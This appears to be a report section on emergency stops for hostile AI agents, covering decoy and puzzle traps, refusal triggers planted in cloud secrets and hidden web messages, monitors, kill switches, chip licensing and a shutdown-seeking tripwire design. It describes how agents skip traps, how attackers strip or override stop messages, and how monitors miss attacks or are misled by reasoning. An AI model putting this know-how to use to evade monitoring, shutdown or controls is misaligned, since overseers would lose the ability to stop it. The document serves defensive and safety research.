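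Solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. A small model could write puzzles that slowed much larger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7. In a test on a live website, an agent passed all the gates in two to five minutes, while human volunteers took 11 minutes and solved only some of them. A gate that is harder for people than for agents would be a poor choice for a public website, especially one that people need in an emergency.

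The delay adds up only for someone who needs to enter many times. A scraper that had to pass the gates a million times, at two minutes each, would need nearly four years of agent time, though it could divide this among many agents. An intruder who needs one password from one server would lose a few minutes. Kumar and colleagues designed their gates against scraping and floods of requests, where a delay on each visit makes sense, but an emergency brake would have to work on an agent that has already got in.

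### What a defender can do with the time

OpenAI has also recommended slowing hostile agents down, but by deceiving them. Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI gave a briefing on the Hugging Face break-in at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 (SC Media, 2026). *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes their advice to invest in decoy credentials and other deception. An agent that finds a password then has to consider whether it will work or set off an alarm. The speakers concluded, "Uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker." CounterCraft, another company that sells decoys, gives the same account of the talk.

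Suppose one password in ten is a decoy that sets off an alarm. An intruder that tries ten at random has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of avoiding every decoy. An agent can improve its odds by examining each password first, but that takes time and tokens. The defender therefore benefits whether the agent is slowed down or detected, even if it never gets stuck.

The advice fits what went wrong in July. Hugging Face's security software picked up signs of the intrusion but didn't rate the alert as critical or call the staff on duty. Thousands of failed attempts hid the important events. Cox argues that an alarm from a decoy password is easier to act on because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. Cox, who works for Tracebit, admits to a vendor's bias and doesn't claim that the company's refusal triggers would have stopped the July agents.

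A delay is of little use if nobody knows about the attack, and an alarm may come too late without a delay. Tracebit's baseline already included canaries, but the agents still reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs, 41 of them within five minutes. With all nine traps, no agent reached an objective within five minutes. If a canary had gone off at the start of each of the 70 runs with all nine traps, software that cut off the agent's account within five minutes would have acted in time in every one.

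People need longer to respond. The encrypted decoys gave a defender about half an hour before GLM reached its first objective. That may be enough time to wake an engineer and disable one account, but the engineer in the earlier example needed six hours to change every password. Tracebit's tests ended after two hours, so they could not show a delay that long.

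## Why capable systems would get past a computation trap

An agent can skip any work it doesn't need to do to reach its goal. If the Hugging Face engineer plants a file with a puzzle in it, the intruding agent can close the file and go on attacking the servers. But if the engineer encrypts a database that the agent wants, the agent has to find or guess the key before it can read the data.

A trap made of optional work holds an agent only while the agent overestimates the work's value. Required work doesn't depend on that mistake, but it protects only one resource, and the agent can still do other things.

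### When a rational agent stops thinking

Computer scientists have long studied how a machine should decide whether to keep thinking, a subject they call metareasoning. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied the idea to a medical program that had to control how much effort it spent on a problem before acting. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the theory that later work builds on. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies to systems like those in this report's examples. It can be written like this:

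VOC(c) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

Here c is a computation, such as another page of reasoning, b is the agent's present beliefs, and b′ is its beliefs after the computation. U(a | b) is how good action a looks given beliefs b, "max" selects the best action, and E averages over the possible results of the computation. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the cost of thinking. When no computation has a positive value, a rational agent stops thinking and acts.

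Suppose the planted puzzle appears to guard a password worth $40 to the attacker. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the puzzle is genuine. Each ten-minute attempt has a 50% chance of solving a genuine puzzle and no chance of solving a fake one. An attempt costs $1 in computation and lost time.

The expected gain from the first attempt is 0.2 × 0.5 × $40 = $4, so the attempt is worth making. If it fails, the agent should lower its estimate that the puzzle is genuine to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. The table continues the calculation.

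| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the puzzle is genuine | Expected gain from another attempt | Value after the $1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| 1 | 11% | $2.22 | $1.22 |
| 2 | 6% | $1.18 | $0.18 |
| 3 | 3% | $0.61 | −$0.39 |

The agent gives up after three attempts, which take half an hour. If the password were worth 100 times as much, or $4,000, the agent would make nine attempts, so it would be held only three times as long. To hold it for the six hours the engineer needed to change every password, the password would have to be worth about $275 billion.

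These numbers depend on the agent expecting to solve a genuine puzzle quickly. If it expects a long job, ten minutes without success is weak evidence of a trap, and it will keep trying longer. This may partly explain why Tracebit's encrypted decoys, which took real effort to crack, delayed GLM by 27 minutes.

No real agent follows the theory exactly. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, as Russell and Wefald themselves recognized. An agent that tried to find the ideal moment to stop could use more computation on that question than on the puzzle.

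Simple approximations still help, such as looking only one step ahead to judge whether the next computation is worth the resources it would use. Programs that plan by simulating possible futures have used this rule to outperform programs without one. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes related methods, which choose what to simulate by how much it is likely to improve the decision. In the password example, looking one step ahead gives the ideal answer, because each failure makes the next attempt less promising.

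*Learning to select computations* (2017) treats thinking as a series of steps that each use resources, and the agent can always choose to stop. To work, a trap would have to keep the agent from choosing to stop. Software can also make that choice for the agent. The stopping rule that Wang and colleagues tested does roughly this by abandoning a problem when the model's confidence stays low, without calculating the value of continuing or stopping.

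### Other ways past a puzzle

An agent may not need to think about the puzzle, just as OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the decoys in OverThink. If the model does start working on it, a time limit in the harness can end the attempt.

Agents can also hand calculations to ordinary programs. A model reasoning in words at 100 tokens a second would spend about three and a half minutes on the Sudoku puzzles in the OverThink experiments. An agent with a command line can write a short program that solves an ordinary Sudoku in under a second.

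Some calculations are slow even for an ordinary program, but the model can run the program in the background and work on something else instead of waiting for the result.

A single trap matters even less when copies of a system run in parallel, and later copies may benefit from earlier ones. While building its test range, Tracebit found by accident that agents were discovering footholds left by earlier agents, so it now starts each run in a blank environment. Some agents also noticed that their Amazon cloud environment was fake, so a trap's designer can't assume that an agent will examine only the puzzle.

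### Problems that no computer can solve

A more ambitious proposal is to use a problem that no computer could solve, however fast. In *Implication of Uncomputable Problems*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Nathan1123 (2025) asked whether such mathematical limits on computers could be used to contain or shut down an uncooperative AI.

The best-known limit is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever.

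Suppose a checker, H, could correctly predict whether any program would finish on any input. One could then use H to build a program, D, that takes the text of any program and does the opposite of what H predicts that program would do with its own text. If H predicts that the program will finish, D runs forever, and if H predicts that it will run forever, D finishes. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts D will do, so H is wrong about at least one program.

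The post also mentions busy beavers, which are the programs of a given size, for a very simple kind of computer, that write the most symbols before finishing. Even tiny ones can run for an extremely long time. In 2021, the record for programs with six states (roughly, six internal settings) was more than 10^36,534 steps. For comparison, the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms.

Neither result forces a machine to keep working on a problem it can't solve. Turing's theorem rules out a method that is right in every case, but many individual cases are easy. When a case is too hard, a program can stop after a set time and report that it found no answer, just as people set aside problems they can't solve.

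A trap can run forever without containing an unsolvable problem. A program that counts upward never finishes because it has no instruction to stop, even though each step is easy. An agent that can drop a task can still stop, no matter how hard the task is.

A commenter called Viliam raised a similar objection in the LessWrong discussion, pointing out that the limit on calculating busy beavers applies to humans too. Viliam thought an AI told that it couldn't calculate one would probably not care, though this might depend on how the AI was built.

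Nathan1123 then suggested a shutdown system that an AI could disable only by solving the halting problem. Viliam replied that anyone who knew how to build such a system could probably build one that cannot be disabled at all.

This seems right, but the difficulty is in making "only" true. The designer would have to make sure that the AI couldn't cut the power to the shutdown system, change its software or persuade a person to turn it off. If the designer could block all of those routes, it would make sense to build the system without its off switch, and the halting problem would then serve no purpose.

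The lock would also have trouble checking answers, because it couldn't test a claimed solution on every possible program. If it used a program whose behavior the designer already knew, the AI might work out that case too.

### Who the halting problem limits

The halting problem appears in research on containing AI, but there it limits the people or programs checking the AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) asked in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* whether a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans.

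A perfect harm checker is impossible because it would solve Turing's halting problem. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, so a perfect harm checker could determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved no program can do.

They then assume that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, could run any program. It follows that no single algorithm could always decide correctly whether to let the machine act. They accept that approximate checks are possible, but some chance of error would always remain.

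The theorem gives no way to trap an AI, because it is a guard who has to prove that the AI is safe. The AI can keep working even if the guard can't do so. If anything, the theorem makes an emergency stop more desirable, since checking an AI beforehand can never be perfect.

Even as a limit on checking, the result is narrower than it may sound. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, argues that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints one sentence and stops is predictable, and researchers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, behave as intended.

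CSER also doubts that a system running arbitrary programs would count as superintelligent. A capable system would choose programs that were likely to finish and help with its task. The same reasoning about the value of computation applies to an agent that comes across an endless puzzle.

### Locks that require work

Recognizing that the work is tedious no longer helps the agent when it can't reach its goal without doing the work. Client puzzles are one example of such work. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes how they protect a server from people who try to overload it by opening huge numbers of connections. The server sends each visitor a proof-of-work puzzle, like the ones Anubis uses, and sets aside resources for the visitor only after checking the solution.

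The delay is adjustable, so a defender might hope to use a much harder puzzle as a brake. Suppose a gate requires 2^35 guesses on average. A machine that makes a million guesses a second would need about nine and a half hours. But an attacker with a thousand such machines would need only 34 seconds, while a customer with one laptop would still need nine and a half hours. (Cryptographers have designed puzzles whose steps must run one after another, which removes the advantage of extra machines. Customers would still have to wait.)

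The language model can look for another way in while it waits. Fayolle and colleagues note that a bot can also send such puzzles to outside servers, and that Anubis's own documentation recommends combining proof of work with stronger methods, such as identifying bots by their technical traces.

Required work can occasionally become a trap. In one design for client puzzles, a visitor who gets no service solves harder and harder puzzles until the server accepts. *Revisiting Client Puzzles for State Exhaustion Attacks Resilience* (2018) describes how an attacker could congest the visitor's connection, so that the visitor wrongly treats the lack of service as a sign that the server requires a harder puzzle, and wastes more and more computation. This works on a program that will do any amount of computation to connect, but a visitor that weighed the computation against the value of the connection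 would eventually give up.

The same paper finds client puzzles useful against floods of connections but, like earlier critiques, finds no "magical" properties that make them practical everywhere. An intruder who needs only one connection has to solve only one puzzle, and solving it doesn't reduce the harm they can do afterward.

Encryption is much harder to get past than a computation trap. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need around 10^19 years to try them all, so ordinary improvements in hardware make no practical difference.

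A capable agent would know this and would look for a copy of the key, or for a person or program that already had access, instead of guessing. In July the intruding agents stole credentials, which give an attacker access without any guessing. Encryption may keep the database safe, but it wouldn't use up the agent's computation.

An agent won't attempt work that it recognizes as impossible, and work that it can finish will eventually end. That leaves the designer of a brake with work that looks possible but isn't. The agent doesn't really have to do such work, so the trap again depends on the agent making a mistake.

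### How cost barriers wear away

A barrier that relies on cost gets weaker as computation gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year.

In Tracebit's October trials, all nine traps together raised the cost of each objective 23-fold, to $31.10. If the cost of running an equally capable agent falls 13-fold a year, the time t needed to cancel that increase is given by 13^t = 23:

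t = ln 23 / ln 13 ≈ 1.22 years, or about 15 months

Other estimates differ somewhat. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a rough range of 5- to 10-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.23-fold a year for solving AIME problems and 24.5-fold for an easier set of mathematics problems.

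| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Time to cancel a 23-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached performance | 75-fold | 9 months, if the initial rate lasted |
| Roodman and Bye, overall | 13-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, rough range | 5- to 10-fold | 16 to 23 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 24 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, AIME problems | 3.23-fold | 32 months |

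None of these estimates cover the cost of break-ins, which also need tools and repeated attempts. But even the slowest estimated rate would cancel the increase in less than three years, and $31.10 is already a small sum to an attacker who wants something valuable.

A lower price per token doesn't by itself shorten a delay, because tokens can become cheaper without being generated faster. But newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same task. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. If later models make similar gains on the work in a trap, both the delay and the cost will shrink.

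Cheaper computation makes it easier to recover from a trap, but it also gives a system less reason to leave. If each attempt at the $40 password cost a thirteenth as much, a rational agent would make seven attempts before giving up instead of three.

Falling token prices can weaken deception less than they weaken exhaustion. Most of the 23-fold increase came from agents reaching fewer objectives. Cheaper tokens would let an attacker repeat the failed attempts more often, but wouldn't by themselves make the models recognize that the report is fake. The defender's expenses also stay low, because Tracebit can set a trap once and doesn't have to spend tokens each time an attacker does.

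Some barriers depend on a belief that machines can't do a particular task. *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019) explains that CAPTCHAs, which are meant to tell people from bots, rest on the assumption that an attacker's program is no better at the task than the best program known to researchers. Progress in AI undermines that assumption, and web agents now get past some visual puzzles.

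### Whether curiosity keeps agents vulnerable

The best reply to these arguments is that an agent can't ignore everything that might be a trap and still be effective. Tracebit argues that attacking agents have to explore unfamiliar systems and follow promising leads, and that defenders can exploit this curiosity. The company admits to a bias, but expects it to be very difficult to train a model that attacks effectively and never falls for deception.

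The theory supports part of this. In the password example, the first attempt was a good decision even though the puzzle was probably fake. An agent that refused to try it would save $1 but give up an expected $4. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* reports a similar drawback of suspicion. In its trials, an agent warned about traps also rejected 94% of harmless material.

Recent evidence shows that agents keep looking. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that all 59 runs of ARTEX, an attack framework that others are already modifying, touched a canary, most within five minutes. Chee's *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (2026) reports that research by the security companies Horizon3.ai and Ensign InfoSecurity also found that AI models often fall for decoys.

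But an agent can touch a canary in a single step. These results are encouraging for someone who wants an alarm, but they don't show that an agent will stay with a trap for hours. An agent that touches a canary can still leave a trap quickly, because the first look at something unknown may be worth a great deal and the hundredth almost nothing.

There is some evidence that agents stay in these traps too long. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes a run in which GLM encountered 825 pages built from the same six fragments. GLM identified the decoy as effectively endless but still investigated it. A perfectly rational agent would have left sooner, so the theory overstates how well current models protect themselves.

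The most successful model in those trials, Astra, also ran for much longer when it faced all nine traps. But that time includes useful investigation as well as work on decoys, and some of it came after Astra had reached an objective. With the fake security report alone, Astra reached its objectives sooner than it did without the report.

So curiosity will probably keep some agents vulnerable, though mostly to short delays. A defender could try to add up those delays by planting many traps, since each new puzzle might be worth a look, but the agent can learn from the earlier ones. Using the figures in the password example, it should skip all such puzzles once it believes that fewer than one in twenty are genuine.

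It would then skip the genuine ones too. That could protect a real password, much as the fake report protected real targets, but the agent would keep running, with more time for other things.

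## Inputs and switches that stop a system outright

An agent that leaves a computation trap resumes its attack, whereas a refusal trigger is meant to end the attack. The trigger is text that makes a model decline to continue because of its safety training. A defender can plant it in the same places as a puzzle, and it takes very little computation because the agent only has to read a short passage and refuse.

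### Refusal triggers in a cloud account

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports a test of refusal triggers in July, three months before the company's trials of time-wasting traps. Five models attacked a mock company account on Amazon's cloud service. The account had about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Each agent started with few permissions and was told to explore everything and do as much as it could without destroying anything. In some of the 152 runs, the account also contained one fake secret with a trigger inside.

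| Result | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that gained administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Runs that also left a way back in | 36% | 1% |
| Runs that completed any attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

The fake secret was also a canary. No run completed an attack path without touching a canary, so even when the trigger failed, the defender would have had an alarm that needed no extra computation.

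The runs without the trigger also had no canary, so the comparison doesn't separate the trigger's effect from the canary's. The canary alone probably did little to stop the agents, since ordinary canaries stopped almost none of the runs in Tracebit's October trials.

The triggers stopped the two strongest attackers most reliably. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the trigger and in none with it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an attack path in 90% of runs without the trigger and in none with it. Kimi K2.6, a weaker attacker, still completed one in 22% of runs with the trigger. Deception, by contrast, worked worst on the most capable model. Tracebit also found that the most serious attacks require a lot of exploration, which nearly always leads the agent to the trigger before it finishes.

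With five models and two conditions, each combination had only about 15 runs. Opus failed every run with the trigger, but if there were 15 of them, its true success rate could still be as high as about 18%. Many copies would again help the attacker. If each of twenty independent copies has a 5% chance of gaining administrator access, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

Which trigger works depends on the model. References to dangerous biology stopped the Western models, and references to sensitive Chinese politics often stopped Chinese models that ran on Chinese providers' services. In at least one example, DeepSeek's service ended the run with a content error, so the stop may have come from the provider's filter rather than the model. An attacker who ran the same model on private machines would avoid such a filter.

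Text that makes a model refuse when the model has read little else usually fails in the middle of an attack, after the model has read tens of thousands of other tokens. Tracebit discarded most of its candidate triggers for this reason.

### Models without safety training

The main objection, which Bruce Schneier raised in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026), is that the method works only on agents that have guardrails to trigger. He predicted that more attackers will use local models without them. Tracebit had not tested such models.

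A trigger is also unnecessary when a model's safeguards are very strict. Tracebit could test Opus only because Anthropic had granted an exception for hacking research, and the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model blocked the experiment. A refusal trigger is therefore most useful against a model that will break into a network but refuses to discuss certain other subjects, and attackers can look for a model that will do both.

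Attackers can also change the harness. A commenter on Schneier's post expected them to notice that their agents had stopped, read the logs and filter out the text. Tracebit publishes its triggers so that other defenders can use them, which also makes the triggers easier to filter. It accepts that attackers will adapt and doesn't claim that the method will stop them completely.

### Stop messages on websites

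Websites can carry similar text. *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent* (Lee and Park, 2025) describes AutoGuard, a system that writes messages for AI agents and hides them in web pages where human visitors can't see them. One language model writes a message, another judges whether it made a test agent refuse, and the first revises it after repeated failures.

They tested the messages on three imitation websites. The agents had to collect personal data, write divisive replies to political news, or look for security flaws. Each task had 11 differently worded requests, ten of which disguised its purpose. The agents attempted each request ten times.

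AutoGuard's message stopped 98 of 110 attempts by GPT-4o to collect personal data. A simple hidden order to refuse stopped one, and a legal warning stopped seven. But the results varied greatly between models and tasks. AutoGuard stopped GPT-5 in 94% of attempts to find security flaws but only 14% of attempts to write divisive replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for security flaws despite the message in about 95% of attempts.

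OpenAI's commercial ChatGPT agent was much harder to stop. In ten attempts at each of three tasks, the message stopped it four times, twice and once. The agent sometimes treated the message as a prompt injection, which is text planted to take control of a model, and asked its user whether to continue, so a malicious user could tell it to go on.

AI companies train agents to ignore instructions from strangers' web pages, because criminals use such instructions to steal data. Better protection against criminals will often make an agent more resistant to a defender's message too, which is a problem for any stop that works through text.

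### How KillBench counts a stop

A later version of the work, KillBench, tests more kinds of text and newer models on eight kinds of harmful task, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Each combination of text, model and agent had 550 trials.

KillBench counts a success only if the agent refuses in the step where it first sees the text or in the next one, and then does nothing more toward its task. The test harness retried failed calls to the model up to three times, so a refusal stopped the agent only if the model kept refusing on the retries.

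The table shows two of the four kinds of text: AutoGuard's message and a forged order made to look like it came from the system running the agent. In the "bypass" columns, the attacker has also given the agent standing instructions that work against the defense.

| Model | AutoGuard | AutoGuard, bypass | Forged order | Forged order, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 19% | 97% | 20% |
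| Grok 4.3 | 74% | 32% | 89% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 48% | 13% | 45% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 1% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, uncensored | 39% | – | 36% | – |

*Share of trials in which the agent halted, leaving out those in which it refused the task without the text's help.*

The attacker's instructions greatly reduced the success rate for every model that faced them. An attacker can write them once and use them everywhere, whereas retraining a model takes more effort, so the bypass columns are a better guide to how well the text works against an attacker who expects it.

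The last row is a partial answer to Schneier. An uncensored model, one with its safety training removed or weakened, still halted in more than a third of trials. This may be partly because models follow orders as well as safety rules, so a model that ignores legal warnings may still obey a message that appears to come from its operator. In cybercrime trials, the forged order stopped the uncensored model 48% of the time, AutoGuard's message stopped it 14% of the time, and a legal warning never did.

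Lee and Park also tried strings of mostly meaningless text that an automated search had found with full access to one open model. The strings halted the agent in only about 14% of trials even on that model, and in 3% on another. A website's owner doesn't know which model an attacker will use, so readable messages are more practical.

Either kind of trigger can stop harmless agents. The message that AutoGuard selected for KillBench tells an agent to refuse every task on the page, so it might also stop an assistant reading the page for a blind user. Tracebit's method allows more precision, because a defender who uses one company's models can choose a trigger that mainly affects another company's models, and can put it in a secret that an agent doing ordinary maintenance has no reason to open.

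### Pausing a run

A switch outside the model doesn't depend on what the model reads. OpenAI revised its procedures after the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios, the company believes its current monitoring would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new procedure. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish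 within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The rule favors stopping when people are unsure. It also requires extra computation for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the computation being monitored. The operator chooses this extra work and can plan for it, unlike the extra computation in a trap.

The two half-hour periods total up to an hour. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), a summary of Tracebit's July study, reports that the top models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average in the company's earlier tests. A pause that waits for people could come too late for agents that fast. According to Axios, OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

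An automatic switch still needs a reliable monitor to trigger it. Axios describes an Anthropic test in which a monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed half of them in all ten attempts and caught only eight consistently. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that the reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's goals accurately. OpenAI's system also examines actions and internal activity, which should help.

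Once an operator pauses a system, it can stay paused until people choose to restart it, which no puzzle can ensure. After OpenAI noticed unwanted behavior in an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods, it paused access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

External pauses can also stop useful research along with anything dangerous. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

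### Blocking what an agent needs

An operator can also leave the model running and take away its access. Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, the product can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. The model may continue to generate commands, but any system that requires those credentials will reject the commands.

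MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only for the access the product controls. An agent that has stolen a different password, or found a flaw that lets it in without one, can continue.

The Hugging Face engineer could also revoke the company's own credentials without knowing who runs the intruding model. This would protect the company's servers, but the agent could still attack someone else.

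Stopping the agent everywhere requires control of the machines that run it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider this relatively straightforward while the system is confined to datacenters. They rate datacenter-level controls as having high technological readiness, meaning no technical obstacle prevents their use. Someone still has to find the right datacenter, for example by tracing the agent's internet address.

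They doubt that anyone could shut down a system that has spread to many personal computers. They list options for further research, including cutting parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. These would make bad emergency brakes, because hospitals and everyone else in the area would also lose power or equipment.

If chips needed permission to run, an authority would not have to search for individual machines. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed an "operating license" for AI chips. A chip would work only with a valid license, so an authority could stop it by withholding one. How quickly the chip stopped would depend on the design. If each license lasted 24 hours and nobody could revoke it early, a chip could run for up to a day after the authority decided to stop it.

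Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues are more pessimistic about using chips to enforce limits, and judge that the technology lacks even working prototypes. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build in the mechanism, because otherwise an attacker could use chips without it.

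### A legal duty to have a switch

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with a Republican co-sponsor. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from generating output, suspend accounts that pose a risk, and shut the model down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them.

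The bill tells the government to consider measures ranging from throttling a system to shutting it down. Throttling can include making a model generate output more slowly or giving it less computing power. This slows the model, as a computation trap is supposed to, but by withholding computation instead of adding work. The company can throttle every copy it runs, and the agent can't skip the throttling.

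After a stop, the bill might also require companies to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and it would require the government to consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

A proposed bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that companies that disobey could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would not cover an attacker who runs an open model on private machines.

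### A tripwire that the AI wants to trigger

An AI might try to disable any of these switches. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers removing that motive by giving the AI the goal of being shut down, which earlier work had also suggested. The AI would do useful work as its second choice, when it can't reach the switch.

In Conitzer's design, the AI works inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it, and the inner one is deliberately weak, with a shutdown button just outside it. An AI with dangerous abilities can use them to leave the inner sandbox and press the button, while an AI without them can't reach the button and so does its work.

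For example, if the designers worry about an AI gaining unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits, and tell the AI where the page is. An AI that gained this access could then quickly get the shutdown it wants. This AI would try to trigger its tripwires, whereas the older containment guidelines were based on the expectation that an advanced AI would evade them.

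Some of the ways out could be puzzles that stop the AI when it solves them, whereas a computation trap stops it while it is failing to solve one. Conitzer prefers puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves, because if a solution took years, people might have come to depend on the AI by the time it shut itself down. An AI might also waste time trying to escape, so the design should make it rational to give up after a short while and do the useful work.

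The main difficulty is that the designers would have to foresee every dangerous ability and make sure each one leads the AI to the button before it leads to harm. If they overlook an ability to manipulate people, for instance, the AI could start influencing the people it talks to while still inside the inner sandbox.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that the method would prevent dangerous AI, but the proof needs three further assumptions. AI abilities must grow gradually enough for people to test an AI that can reach the button before they build a dangerous one. The AI must press the button immediately. People must then stop building stronger systems rather than strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

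The assumption about pressing the button may be the hardest to check. Training might produce an AI that appears to want a shutdown during tests but behaves differently elsewhere. An AI that does want a shutdown could pursue it destructively, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. Conitzer therefore presents the method as an addition to other safeguards. The method also requires control over the AI's goals and surroundings, so it can't be used against someone else's AI.

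### When the defender controls neither the model nor its harness

Inputs that exhaust computation are most useful to someone who, like the Hugging Face engineer, can't pause the hostile model, cap its tokens or take away its chips.

If the model has safety training, a refusal trigger is a better first choice than a puzzle because it can end the run. But the attacker may have removed that training or told the agent to ignore stop messages. A hard puzzle might still delay such an agent, as Tracebit's encrypted decoys delayed GLM by about 27 minutes without making it refuse.

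Cox reports that canaries gave defenders about eight minutes of warning in Tracebit's earlier tests. Another 27 minutes would bring the total to roughly 35, although the two figures come from different tests. An engineer could disconnect a server in that time. If software can disconnect it within seconds of the canary's alarm, the extra minutes add little.

So at best, exhaustion gains time to use another switch. It is most useful when the attacker's model won't refuse, the agent needs what the trap appears to guard, and the defender needs minutes rather than hours to respond.

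The table compares the four approaches on the six tests for an emergency brake.

| Test | Exhaustion inputs | Refusal triggers | Token caps | External shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the system | Only agents that open the trap | Only agents that read the text | Every request through the operator's software | Every copy on machines or accounts the operator controls |
| Works the first time | Unreliable; often a delay without a stop | Often, but varies greatly by model | Yes, for the tokens it counts | Usually, if someone detects the problem in time |
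| Lasts until people release it | No | No; the attacker can start a new run | The limit lasts, but the agent can continue with another response | Yes |
| Leaves work in a safe state | No | No; the agent may stop halfway | No; it may cut off a response halfway | Only with preparation, such as a backup system |
| Spares bystanders | Can slow other users of the same hardware | Can stop harmless agents | Cuts off some legitimate long answers | Can interrupt legitimate users and research |
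| Works when the target knows about it | Poorly; the agent can skip optional work | Poorly; the attacker can filter the text or tell the agent to ignore it | Yes, if the agent can't change the software | Yes, if the agent can't disable the switch or run elsewhere |
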